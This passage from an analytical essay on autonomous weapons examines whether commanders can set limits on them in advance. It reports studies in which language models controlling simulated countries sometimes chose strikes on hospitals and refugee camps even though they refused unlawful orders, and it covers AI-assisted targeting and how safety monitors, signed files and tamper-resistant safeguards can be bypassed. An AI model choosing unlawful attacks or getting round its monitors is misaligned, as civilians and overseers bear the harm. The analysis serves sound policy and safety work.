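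In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six fictional countries, with one of three models controlling all six countries in each simulation. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five civilian targets, including a refugee camp and a hospital. At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of the simulations with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent of those with LLaMA-3.1.

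Such strikes were still a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation, out of up to 252 actions. Drinkall also acknowledges that half the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. Even so, GPT-4o nearly always refused plainly unlawful requests in the refusal experiment, but sometimes chose an unlawful attack itself when it was one option among many. An army that tested its software only with illegal orders would not detect unlawful attacks the software chose itself.

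### Recognising surrender and wounds

No one can judge before launch whether a particular soldier will surrender. A commander can instruct the weapon how to respond to a surrender, send it against targets where surrender rarely arises, or have a person watch who can call off the attack. Lieblich's argument is strongest here, because the surrender that would decide the matter has not yet happened or failed to happen when the commander sets the limits.

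Choosing vehicles as targets reduces the risk of attacking people who are surrendering, but doesn't remove it. If a tank crew hangs a white sheet from the turret, the tank will still match the weapon's target profile. A munition that attacks radars is less likely to encounter a surrender, though radar crews can surrender too.

Wounded soldiers are even harder for a sensor to recognise, because they may make no gesture. If a thermal camera 300 metres up shows a warm shape lying still in a ditch, it could be someone wounded, asleep or taking aim.

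The written tests are only indirect evidence on this. Johns and colleagues found that questions about detainees and prisoners were among the harder ones, even for the stronger models. But a model answering a question about a prisoner is told that he is a prisoner, whereas a weapon would have to determine that.

Additional Protocol I protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A commander can judge some of those circumstances beforehand. Surrenders are likely from a surrounded garrison that has run out of food, and less likely from artillery crews 20 kilometres behind the front. She could lawfully decide that the risk of attacking someone who was surrendering was low among the artillery crews, but it would be hard to defend sending a weapon that could not detect a white flag against the garrison. In both cases she would only be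 estimating how likely a surrender was, and someone or something would still have to notice one if it happened.

### Estimating proportionality

Disproportionate force was the most common violation by the models in Li and colleagues' study, at 38 per cent of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians at 19 per cent. The best models mostly avoided gross errors, but sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several military aims.

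Li and colleagues' check on the models they used as judges gives some support to making legal judgements in advance, because criteria that experts had set beforehand improved the models' assessments. Five models assessed whether plans were lawful, once with the experts' checklists and once using their own judgement. With the checklists, they agreed with human experts in 88.9 per cent of cases on average, or about 24 of the 27, compared with 71.1 per cent, or about 19, without them. The models also wrongly judged 20 per cent of the lawful plans unlawful without the checklists, compared with 6.2 per cent with them.

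But agreement with experts is a good measure only where experts agree. States differ, for example, on whether to count the advantage of a single strike or of the whole operation, which matters when an army bombs a minor bridge to deceive its enemy. A checklist would have to adopt one of these approaches. It would also need information that is rarely available to a munition, such as how much a particular bridge matters to tomorrow's offensive.

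Drinkall's simulations suggest that letting a machine keep revising its judgement has its own danger. He assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target a typical number of deaths, taken from past conflicts. The average for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because these numbers were fixed for each type of target, the rise reflects a shift towards types where strikes typically kill more people. Lieblich wants people to keep exercising discretion so that they can notice what has changed, but the models' repeated decisions were associated with more harm. A preset cap on casualties would have blocked some of the worst strikes, though a person would still have had to lower the cap whenever the military advantage fell.

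### One threshold in different places

Testers can measure how often a weapon confuses military and civilian objects, which makes telling them apart look like the easiest task to settle in advance. But the same error rate does more harm where there are more civilian vehicles, as the example of the desert and the town showed, so even a strict setting can fail. As an illustration, suppose a group of munitions strikes every truck its software flags as military, and the search area contains 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones. If the software detects 95 per cent of the military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones, the munitions would hit 9.5 of each on average, so half the trucks hit would be civilian.

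A stricter setting detects only 70 per cent of the military trucks but wrongly flags just 0.2 per cent of the civilian ones, so about 5 per cent of the trucks hit would be civilian.

Suppose planners keep the strict value but enlarge the area to include a city, so that it contains the same 10 military trucks and 4,990 civilian ones. The munitions would still hit seven military trucks, but they would also hit about 10 civilian ones.

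| Software setting | Civilian trucks in the area | Military trucks hit | Civilian trucks hit | Civilian share of trucks hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: detects 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 190 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Strict: detects 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 190 | 7 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Strict: detects 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 4,990 | 7 | 10 | 59% |

In general, the civilian share is *fC* / (*dM* + *fC*), where *M* and *C* are the numbers of military and civilian trucks, *d* is the share of military trucks that the software detects and *f* is the share of civilian trucks that it wrongly flags. Testers can measure *d* and *f* before the war, at least for conditions like those of the test. *M* and *C* depend on where and when a commander uses the weapon.

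The size of the area affects whether an attack meets the legal standard, as well as how many people die. According to Sari, Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the smaller area, a truck flagged under the strict setting has a 95 per cent chance of being military. In the larger one it has a 41 per cent chance, which fails even Norway's standard. Sari also considers it misconceived to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the right level depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. A truck about to fire rockets at a town may justify acting on less certainty than one parked at a depot.

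The civilian share in the larger area would return to 5 per cent only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one civilian truck in 13,500. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was that low, testers would need to try the software on about 40,000 civilian trucks like those in the city and see no mistakes.

Lengthening the search has much the same effect as enlarging the area. Suppose the 10 military trucks stay where they are in the smaller area while 190 new civilian trucks drive through every 20 minutes. Under the strict setting, the munitions would have hit as many civilian trucks as military ones after about six hours, and a Harpy NG can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A cap of one strike would limit deaths but not the chance of error, since the first truck hit in the city would still probably be civilian. Changing the type of target can help more. A destroyer,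 for example, has far fewer civilian lookalikes than an army truck.

A ministry or treaty that fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.2 per cent would therefore permit both the search in which one in 20 of the trucks hit is civilian and the search in which more than half are. Planners could tell the two apart before launch by estimating civilian traffic, so a person can make much of this judgement in advance. But the estimate applies only to the area, hours and target type the planners assumed, and someone must redo it whenever any of these changes.

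## What happens when adjustable limits are loosened

Commanders change limits for many reasons besides the traffic in a search area. Governments have tightened limits when they were losing support over civilian deaths, and loosened them after an enemy attack or a change of leader. Autonomous weapons have too short a public record to show how their users would behave over a long war, so the best evidence comes from rules for human crews in Afghanistan, Gaza and the American campaigns since 2025.

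A force can kill many civilians and still judge that it followed the law. In May 2009, American aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, concluded that the strikes were lawful, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). But it also recommended that troops under no direct or imminent threat put avoiding civilian casualties first. If the law allowed these strikes, any rule that gave villagers more protection would have to come from policy.

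### Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, in June 2009. On 2 July he issued a directive, part of which appears in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. He allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, which remain secret. Troops could still defend themselves if they had no other option. McChrystal argued that civilian deaths would turn Afghans against the foreign forces and could lose them the war.

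The *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010), by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), attributes 596 civilian deaths in 2009 to Afghan government and international forces, 28 per cent fewer than in 2008. Air attacks caused 359 of these deaths. In 2010 they caused 171, 52 per cent fewer, even though UNAMA reported that the forces were using aircraft much more.

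Insurgents killed 41 per cent more civilians in 2009 than in 2008, and security incidents rose by about 30 per cent, so less fighting cannot explain the fall. UNAMA credited measures taken by the international forces, including the directive and a clearer command structure. Earlier commanders had also issued directives from 2007 onwards, so the annual figures do not isolate the effect of McChrystal's rule.

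It is better to compare the first half of 2009, before his directive, with the first half of 2010, after it. Deaths from air attacks fell by 64 per cent, according to UNAMA figures that PeaceWomen quotes. This comparison is still rough, because a single incident like Garani can change a half-year total considerably.

In 2017 the United States loosened its limits on air strikes in Afghanistan. Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose* recounts that Defence Secretary James Mattis told Congress he had removed restrictions on the full use of air power. One restriction had allowed aircraft to strike only when the enemy was close to Afghan or American-advised troops. In a study for the Costs of War project, political scientist Neta Crawford estimated that international air strikes killed about 330 per cent more civilians in 2019 than in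 2016.

| Year | Limits on air strikes | Civilians killed from the air |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Tightened in July | 359 |
| 2010 | Tightened again in August | 171 |
| 2017 | Loosened | 154 |
| 2018 | Still loose | 393 |
| 2019 | Still loose | 546 |

The figures for 2009 and 2010 include strikes by Afghan government forces, while the later ones cover only the United States and its allies.

Heavier bombing explains only part of the rise in deaths after 2017. The US Air Force's regional command counted 4,361 weapons released over Afghanistan in 2017 and 7,423 in 2019, but deaths per 100 weapons also roughly doubled, from 3.5 to 7.4. Looser limits may have made each strike more dangerous, or the fighting may have moved closer to people's homes. According to Mother Jones, the military accepted a higher risk of bloodshed to pressure Taliban negotiators. A government with that aim is likely to both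 order more strikes and relax the rules for each one, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate.

### Risks to soldiers

Strict limits can also lead to soldiers' deaths. McChrystal acknowledged in his directive that disciplined use of force "entails risks to our troops". General David Petraeus, who replaced him in 2010, found the directive generally sound but thought that restrictions added by some lower commanders hampered efforts to protect soldiers in difficult situations.

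*Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (ISAF, 2010) describes Petraeus's response. He forbade subordinates to restrict his guidance further without his approval. He also tightened one of his own limits by requiring commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving an air or artillery strike. A commander who could not assess this could not approve the strike, except in two secret circumstances involving risk to ISAF or Afghan troops.

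Petraeus barred everyone below him from either loosening or tightening the limit. A tighten-only setting would have let lower commanders go on adding restrictions. The same problem could arise with autonomous weapons that defend other people. If the officer in charge of one gun narrowed its target profile to avoid mistakes, troops at a neighbouring base might be left unprotected without knowing it.

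It is unclear whether the Afghan restrictions caused more soldiers to die overall. Christopher Kolenda, a former task force commander, argues in War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* that they did not. He calculates that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. The rate rose sharply in between, which he attributes to newly arrived American troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. That is plausible, but the restrictions were also in force during the increase, and Kolenda had helped draft McChrystal's reforms.

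Restraint in using force may protect soldiers later. Four researchers studied military records of civilian casualties and found that insurgent attacks rose locally after ISAF killed civilians. In Helmand province, avoiding ten average-sized incidents would have meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty, according to RFE/RL. Two of the researchers, Felter and Shapiro, later wrote in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017) that it remains unclear how much risk commanders must accept for their own troops. A patrol under fire takes the risk immediately, but the benefit may go to another patrol months later.

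### Gaza

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, a few hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes the order, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and rarely ten or more.

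The army's protocols already contained four levels of risk, which allowed zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level the standard. Officers could now also attack the lowest-ranking fighters, including when the fighters were at home with their families. Dropping a small projectile on a roof to warn the residents became optional, and officers rarely did it.

On 8 October the leadership decided that all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Michael Schmitt, a co-author of *Out of the Loop*, told the Times that officers might take this limit as a quota they had to reach. The leadership removed it two days later.

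The bombing that followed was exceptionally deadly. Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times the highest count it had recorded elsewhere for a comparable period in the decade since its founding. The Gaza health ministry reported more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, without separating civilians from fighters.

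The higher threshold was only one cause. Israel had also widened its list of targets, and it fired nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks. In the first two weeks, 90 per cent of the munitions it dropped were bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. Israel says that Hamas increases the danger by placing fighters and weapons in homes and medical buildings and by operating from tunnels.

Poor estimates of how many people were in a building increased the risk to civilians. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that any given building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November an Israeli strike hit a house in a largely empty neighbourhood of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but relatives had moved in and 52 were inside. By the survivors' count, at least 42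 died. The phone method would have suggested that only a handful of people remained, so the strike might have been allowed even under a threshold of five civilians.

The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement, but said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". A higher threshold does not itself make any particular strike unlawful, but 20 expected deaths would be very hard to justify for one low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat. The order let mid-ranking officers approve such strikes without asking anyone more senior.

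Israel later tightened some of these limits. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those against the most senior commanders. The army had raised the limit within hours but took 29 days to begin lowering it, and the rules were still far looser than before the war.

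### Lavender

Israeli intelligence used a database called Lavender, which lists phone numbers and home addresses of suspected fighters. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

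The military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kingsley partly supports the magazine's report. Three officers told the Times that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant merely because he appeared in Lavender. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the database alone.

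Other units were more careful. Some officers confirmed a target only after overhearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit. Their accounts don't establish how many people died because a unit relied on Lavender. Lavender also only recommended targets and was not an autonomous weapon.

### American rules since 2025

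Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told American generals and admirals in September 2025 that the United States would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He promised troops more authority and "maximum lethality". The speech made his policy public, but the detailed rules are secret, so the exact changes are not publicly known.

Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration in 2025 ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The programme, launched in 2022, included deeper planning before attacks and real-time maps of where civilians were. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel also told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of approval required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Some officials thought the programme would almost certainly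 have reduced casualties over the following year, an informed opinion that cannot be tested.

An American attack on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 may have crossed a limit that no policy can loosen. The administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. Two people survived the first strike, and a further strike killed them. The Washington Post reported in November that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the further strike in order to comply with a spoken instruction from Hegseth to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied giving the instruction, and lawmakers said after a closed briefing that Bradley had denied receiving it. The White House confirmed that Bradley ordered the second strike, and said the strike was lawful.

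Lawmakers who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton said the survivors were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could continue. Representative Jim Himes said they were in clear distress, with a destroyed vessel and no means of moving.

Many lawyers rejected the administration's claim that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If there was no armed conflict, human rights law applied, which allows lethal force only as a last resort. If there was one, humanitarian law protected the survivors as shipwrecked people unless they resumed hostile acts, and trying to right a boat, even one carrying drugs, is a weak basis for claiming that they did. In either case, new rules of engagement could not have authorised killing survivors who were out of the fight.

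### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. President Trump suggested that Iran might be responsible. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding by military investigators that the United States had carried out the strike.

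The main error was relying on old information. Officers at Central Command worked out the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a Times report that Futurism quotes. The site had once been military, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to American reports that the Chinese broadcaster CCTV recounted in September. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

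AI had a large role in the wider campaign. American officials said they used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The system included Anthropic's model Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic disputed this, telling Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the model did not draw up lists of targets.

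None of these reports establishes that AI chose the school. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people. The Pentagon's own review, which it had not published by late September, apparently gives AI a smaller but still important role. The review found that flawed intelligence, old images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline exaggerates the findings.

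People seem to have relied too much on the software by expecting it to do a check that it did not do. Some Central Command staff thought Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to CCTV. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

Another account suggests that staff had enough warning anyway. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that Maven would catch the problem, unless the warnings appeared in a different program or reached different people.

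If the sources are right, somebody loosened a limit without changing any written rule. A warning that staff may dismiss is in effect an adjustable limit, and under time pressure they can turn it off one target at a time. If planners had applied the Joint Chiefs' 2015 requirement for imagery no more than 90 days old to this site and compared the new image with their records, they would have found the school.

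The strike's legality remains in dispute. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amann and Dannenbaum, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), were still examining the evidence in November. An honest mistake about the building would not be a deliberate attack on children, but it could still breach the duty to take precautions, which no commander may waive to save time.

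### When one value reaches every weapon

In all these campaigns, an order had to pass through many people before it affected civilians, and not all of them responded the same way. McChrystal wrote that his directive required a "cultural shift", and some of his officers went further than he had asked. In Gaza, some commanders tried hard to maintain standards after the leadership loosened them, while others became less strict than the protocols required.

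An autonomous weapon would apply a new value without that variation. If a headquarters changed the value in a shared mission file, every munition that loaded the file would apply it, including those launched by crews who would have hesitated. This is an inference from how software works, since it was not tested in any of these wars. The closest precedent is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado partly because its classification criteria were too broad.

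Suppose, in the truck example from the last section, that an army sends out 50 groups of munitions in a day, each to an area with 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones. Under the strict setting, they would hit about 350 military trucks and 19 civilian ones. If headquarters switched every group to the loose setting overnight, the next day's munitions would hit 475 military trucks and 475 civilian ones. That is 125 more military trucks and 456 more civilian ones.

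If the same order went to human crews and half of them kept to the stricter standard, they would hit about 247 civilian trucks in total. Officers could also see that some units were hitting far more civilian vehicles than others and ask why.

Software would spread a stricter limit just as quickly. A commander in McChrystal's position could lower the limit for every munition on the ground without waiting for troops to accept his reasoning. Fixing all settings would prevent loosening but give up this advantage, which a setting that commanders can only tighten would keep.

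Human decisions do not always slow a dangerous change. Officials reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike, and Israeli intelligence officers worked under pressure to propose a certain number of targets each day. That pressure would not affect a munition programmed not to attack when its target data is more than 90 days old, unless someone could raise the limit to, for example, 3,000 days.

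An army also has to learn that a loosened value is killing more civilians before it can decide to tighten it again. In Gaza, 11 officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. The officers therefore had almost no way to tell whether the phone-based estimates were accurate. An army that kept no better count with autonomous weapons could leave a bad value in every munition for months.

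## Whether a limit can hold against the weapon's owner

To loosen a limit on every munition overnight, a headquarters needs write access to all of them. Engineers can restrict who has that access, as they have on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. How well a restriction works depends on who is trying to get around it.

A launch crew might carelessly lengthen a flight, or an officer might do so against orders. The crew has only a control panel and a few minutes. An enemy might capture a munition and try to use it, but it would have no codes, only the weapon and perhaps a laboratory. The government that owns the weapon might decide that the limit is making it lose the war, and it has the weapon, the codes, the factory and the engineers who designed the limit.

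### Signed mission files

In the valley example, the crew had no authority to lengthen the munitions' 40-minute flight. An order alone would leave the change possible, but a digital signature can block it. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a code from the mission file. The munition holds a matching public key, which can check such codes but not create them. If someone changes 40 minutes to 140, the code no longer matches and the munition rejects the file.

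An army could give each role its own signing key. The weapon's testers would sign the library of target profiles, headquarters would sign the caps on area and duration, and the mission commander would sign the values for one flight. The munition's software would check all three signatures and reject any value looser than the caps, even if the commander had signed it, so the commander could set tighter limits than headquarters but not looser ones.

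An old file still has a valid signature, even though it may omit a clinic that opened last week. Each file therefore needs an expiry date and a version number so the munition can reject outdated ones. The munition's software needs protection too, because a technician who can replace it can remove the check. Trusted hardware guards against this with a chip that verifies the software's signature every time the weapon starts.

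A signature proves who approved a value but doesn't show that the value is sensible. It would not have stopped the Patriot battery from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, because the fault lay in the battery's criteria, not in who had loaded them.

Requiring two people to approve a change can catch some bad values. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, describes the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. At least two screened people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised action.

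The ability to check independently matters more than the number of people. Suppose an officer wrongly approves one change in 100. If a colleague is equally fallible but checks independently, they will both approve a wrong change only once in 10,000. If the colleague signs whatever the officer has signed, the rate stays at one in 100. Two people at a launch post with a minute to decide will probably not check independently, so a two-person rule is more useful when a headquarters sets its caps.

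### Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin traces its history in *What is a PAL?* Around 1960, American inspectors visited allied bases in Germany and Turkey and found aircraft loaded with working American nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a lone 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and one of the inspectors, Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

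The locks were therefore originally meant to control weapons in allied hands, more than to stop rogue American officers. The American military resisted them for years, then accepted them because it could disperse locked weapons to more places in a crisis and still control their use. Even so, the defence secretary learned during a quarrel between two NATO members in 1974 that many of the smaller weapons had no locks. Bellovin also repeats a disputed claim that the Pentagon set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros, which would mean that the weapons' owner had chosen to leave a sound lock open.

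A thief can try to guess the code or bypass the lock. Later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass, and only the factory can then repair it. Some weapons also have a system that senses an attempt to reach critical parts and destroys those parts. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an older Department of Defense manual, says only that such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

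Some of the protections used on nuclear weapons would work for a loitering munition. It could erase its keys and target profiles when someone opened the case, so that an enemy could neither load a new mission nor learn which types of vehicle it targets. The enemy could still take out the explosive and use it in another weapon. Nuclear-grade protection would also cost too much for a munition that an army buys by the thousand.

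Keys are harder to manage for weapons in daily use. Bellovin quotes Donald Cotter on the same problem with nuclear codes. Control weakens if too many places hold the codes, but an enemy attack could leave the weapons locked if too few do. If the enemy jammed a brigade's communications every night, the brigade would want its own keys, which would let it change its own limits.

American policy gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The locks on these weapons help ensure that they work only on the president's order, but do not limit what the president may order. Similar locks on autonomous weapons would keep a government's crews and enemies from overriding its limits, but leave the government free to change them.

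### Independent safety features in fuzes

A fuze must set off a warhead and also prevent it from exploding in storage or in the launcher. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing published by the American defence industry association NDIA, describes how the rules developed. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to exploding accidentally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions for a fuze to arm. For an artillery shell, these can be the shock of firing and the spin in flight.

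Another NDIA briefing defines two safety features as independent only if each still works as before when the other fails or someone defeats it. The two must also sense different things, and speed and acceleration do not count as different. According to NDIA, the current American standard requires engineers to look for single causes that could defeat both features and to run tests with safety features subverted.

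Two barriers protect better when they fail independently. Bellovin quotes the physicist Sidney Drell on the electrical barriers in nuclear weapons, each of which fails less than once in 1,000 accidents. Two independent barriers would both fail less than once in a million. But if one in 100 of the faults that defeat the first barrier also defeats the second, the rate rises to roughly one in 100,000. Two programs that read the same camera are even less independent, because mud on the lens can obstruct both.

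Fuzes guard against accidents. A missile deliberately aimed at a school goes through the same launch and flight as any other, so its fuze will arm normally. Bellovin distinguishes such safety mechanisms from security systems, which have to resist a determined adversary.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers cannot fully check a program that flies an aircraft with a neural network, but they can check a much smaller program that monitors it. This is the idea behind run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a May 2016 incident in which the monitored pilot was human. The student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic system predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000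 feet above the ground.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies a common version of the design to systems that use deep learning. A high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, safe controller when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not recheck the monitor each time they change the main controller, because the monitor does not depend on how that controller works. Arkin's ethical governor was also a separate module, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

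The US Air Force has benefited from this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. Its teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the aircraft's safety trip system let the teams update the AI and fly it again within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that two pilots sat in the aircraft on the flights before its first dogfights in 2023 and never had to take control from the AI.

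A monitor has to act before the machine reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which can no longer stop. A munition approaching the edge of its search area needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 50 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 255 metres. If the monitor waited until the munition reached the boundary, the munition would overshoot by about that distance.

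*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a monitor on the X-62A. The monitor enforced a geofence (a boundary on a map), a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a limit of 4 g on the force of manoeuvres. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

The monitor constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape turn immediately, and calculates the smallest safety margin *h* during that turn. It then blends two commands:

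actual command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

The designers choose *β*, which sets how early the monitor intervenes. If *β* were 0.1, for example, the pilot's command would have a weight of 95 per cent at a margin of 30, about 50 per cent at a margin of seven, and zero at a margin of zero.

The monitor passed all 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the manoeuvring limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumed. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point, so the mathematical guarantee holds only as far as the model fits the aircraft.

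This is good evidence that a monitor can hold measurable limits against a careless or disobedient user. However, it comes from one aircraft, and Singletary runs a company that develops such monitors. The trials did not test whether the monitor resists tampering, since the pilot could disengage it and did so at the end of one test. For a neural-network pilot, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) provides evidence from simulations of the same aircraft.

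A monitor that shares a computer with the main controller may also share its faults and its malware. *S3A* (2012) puts the monitor on a separate chip to protect the system if malware infects the main controller. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that even an isolated monitor is trustworthy only if its check is enough to ensure safety.

### Limits inside a neural network

Developers can instead train a limit into the network that controls the weapon. In simulation, they might penalise the network whenever it left the permitted area or aimed at an ambulance. The network would then usually respect the limit in situations like those in training. But the limit would be spread across the same millions of numbers the network uses to recognise tanks and steer the munition, so engineers could not inspect it, sign it or put it on a locked chip separately from the rest of the network.

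Training can also fail when the surroundings change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that performance often falls quickly outside the conditions of training, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. Its example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A geofence on a separate chip would work the same way in both places.

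Later training can weaken a limit without anyone intending it. If engineers retrained a munition to recognise a new tank, they would have to test again whether it still avoided ambulances. A weapon that kept learning during missions would never stay the same long enough to be retested. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that such a weapon almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces need before using it.

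Some researchers are trying to make models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards survive further training by someone who has a copy. Their methods can make safeguards slower and more expensive to remove, but the protection has often turned out weaker when other researchers tested it under different conditions. No published method is known to stop a well-funded owner with enough time and computing power. The added time and expense might stop a small armed group that had captured a drone, but a defence ministry could train another model without the safeguard.

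### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written requirement in every case the proof covers. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to a program similar to Arkin's governor. Their simulated robot moved around a 25-square grid with a hole in the middle that two simulated people might walk into. The program predicted the result of each possible move and kept only those that would harm people least.

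Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen into the hole. The proof covered both people, yet one of them fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. The falls are consistent with the proof because in those cases the hole lay between the robot and the person, so the robot never believed it had a safe path.

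They also verified the program in isolation. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case the program followed its order of priorities, and it chose an action it predicted would put a person in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. The proof does not cover whether the predictions were right.

Engineers could prove that a munition will never dive while its computer calculates that it is outside its search area, but not that the calculated position is correct. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full verification as probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, which is a reason to keep the monitor that enforces the limit small and verify that instead.

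### A boundary on a map and a rule about people

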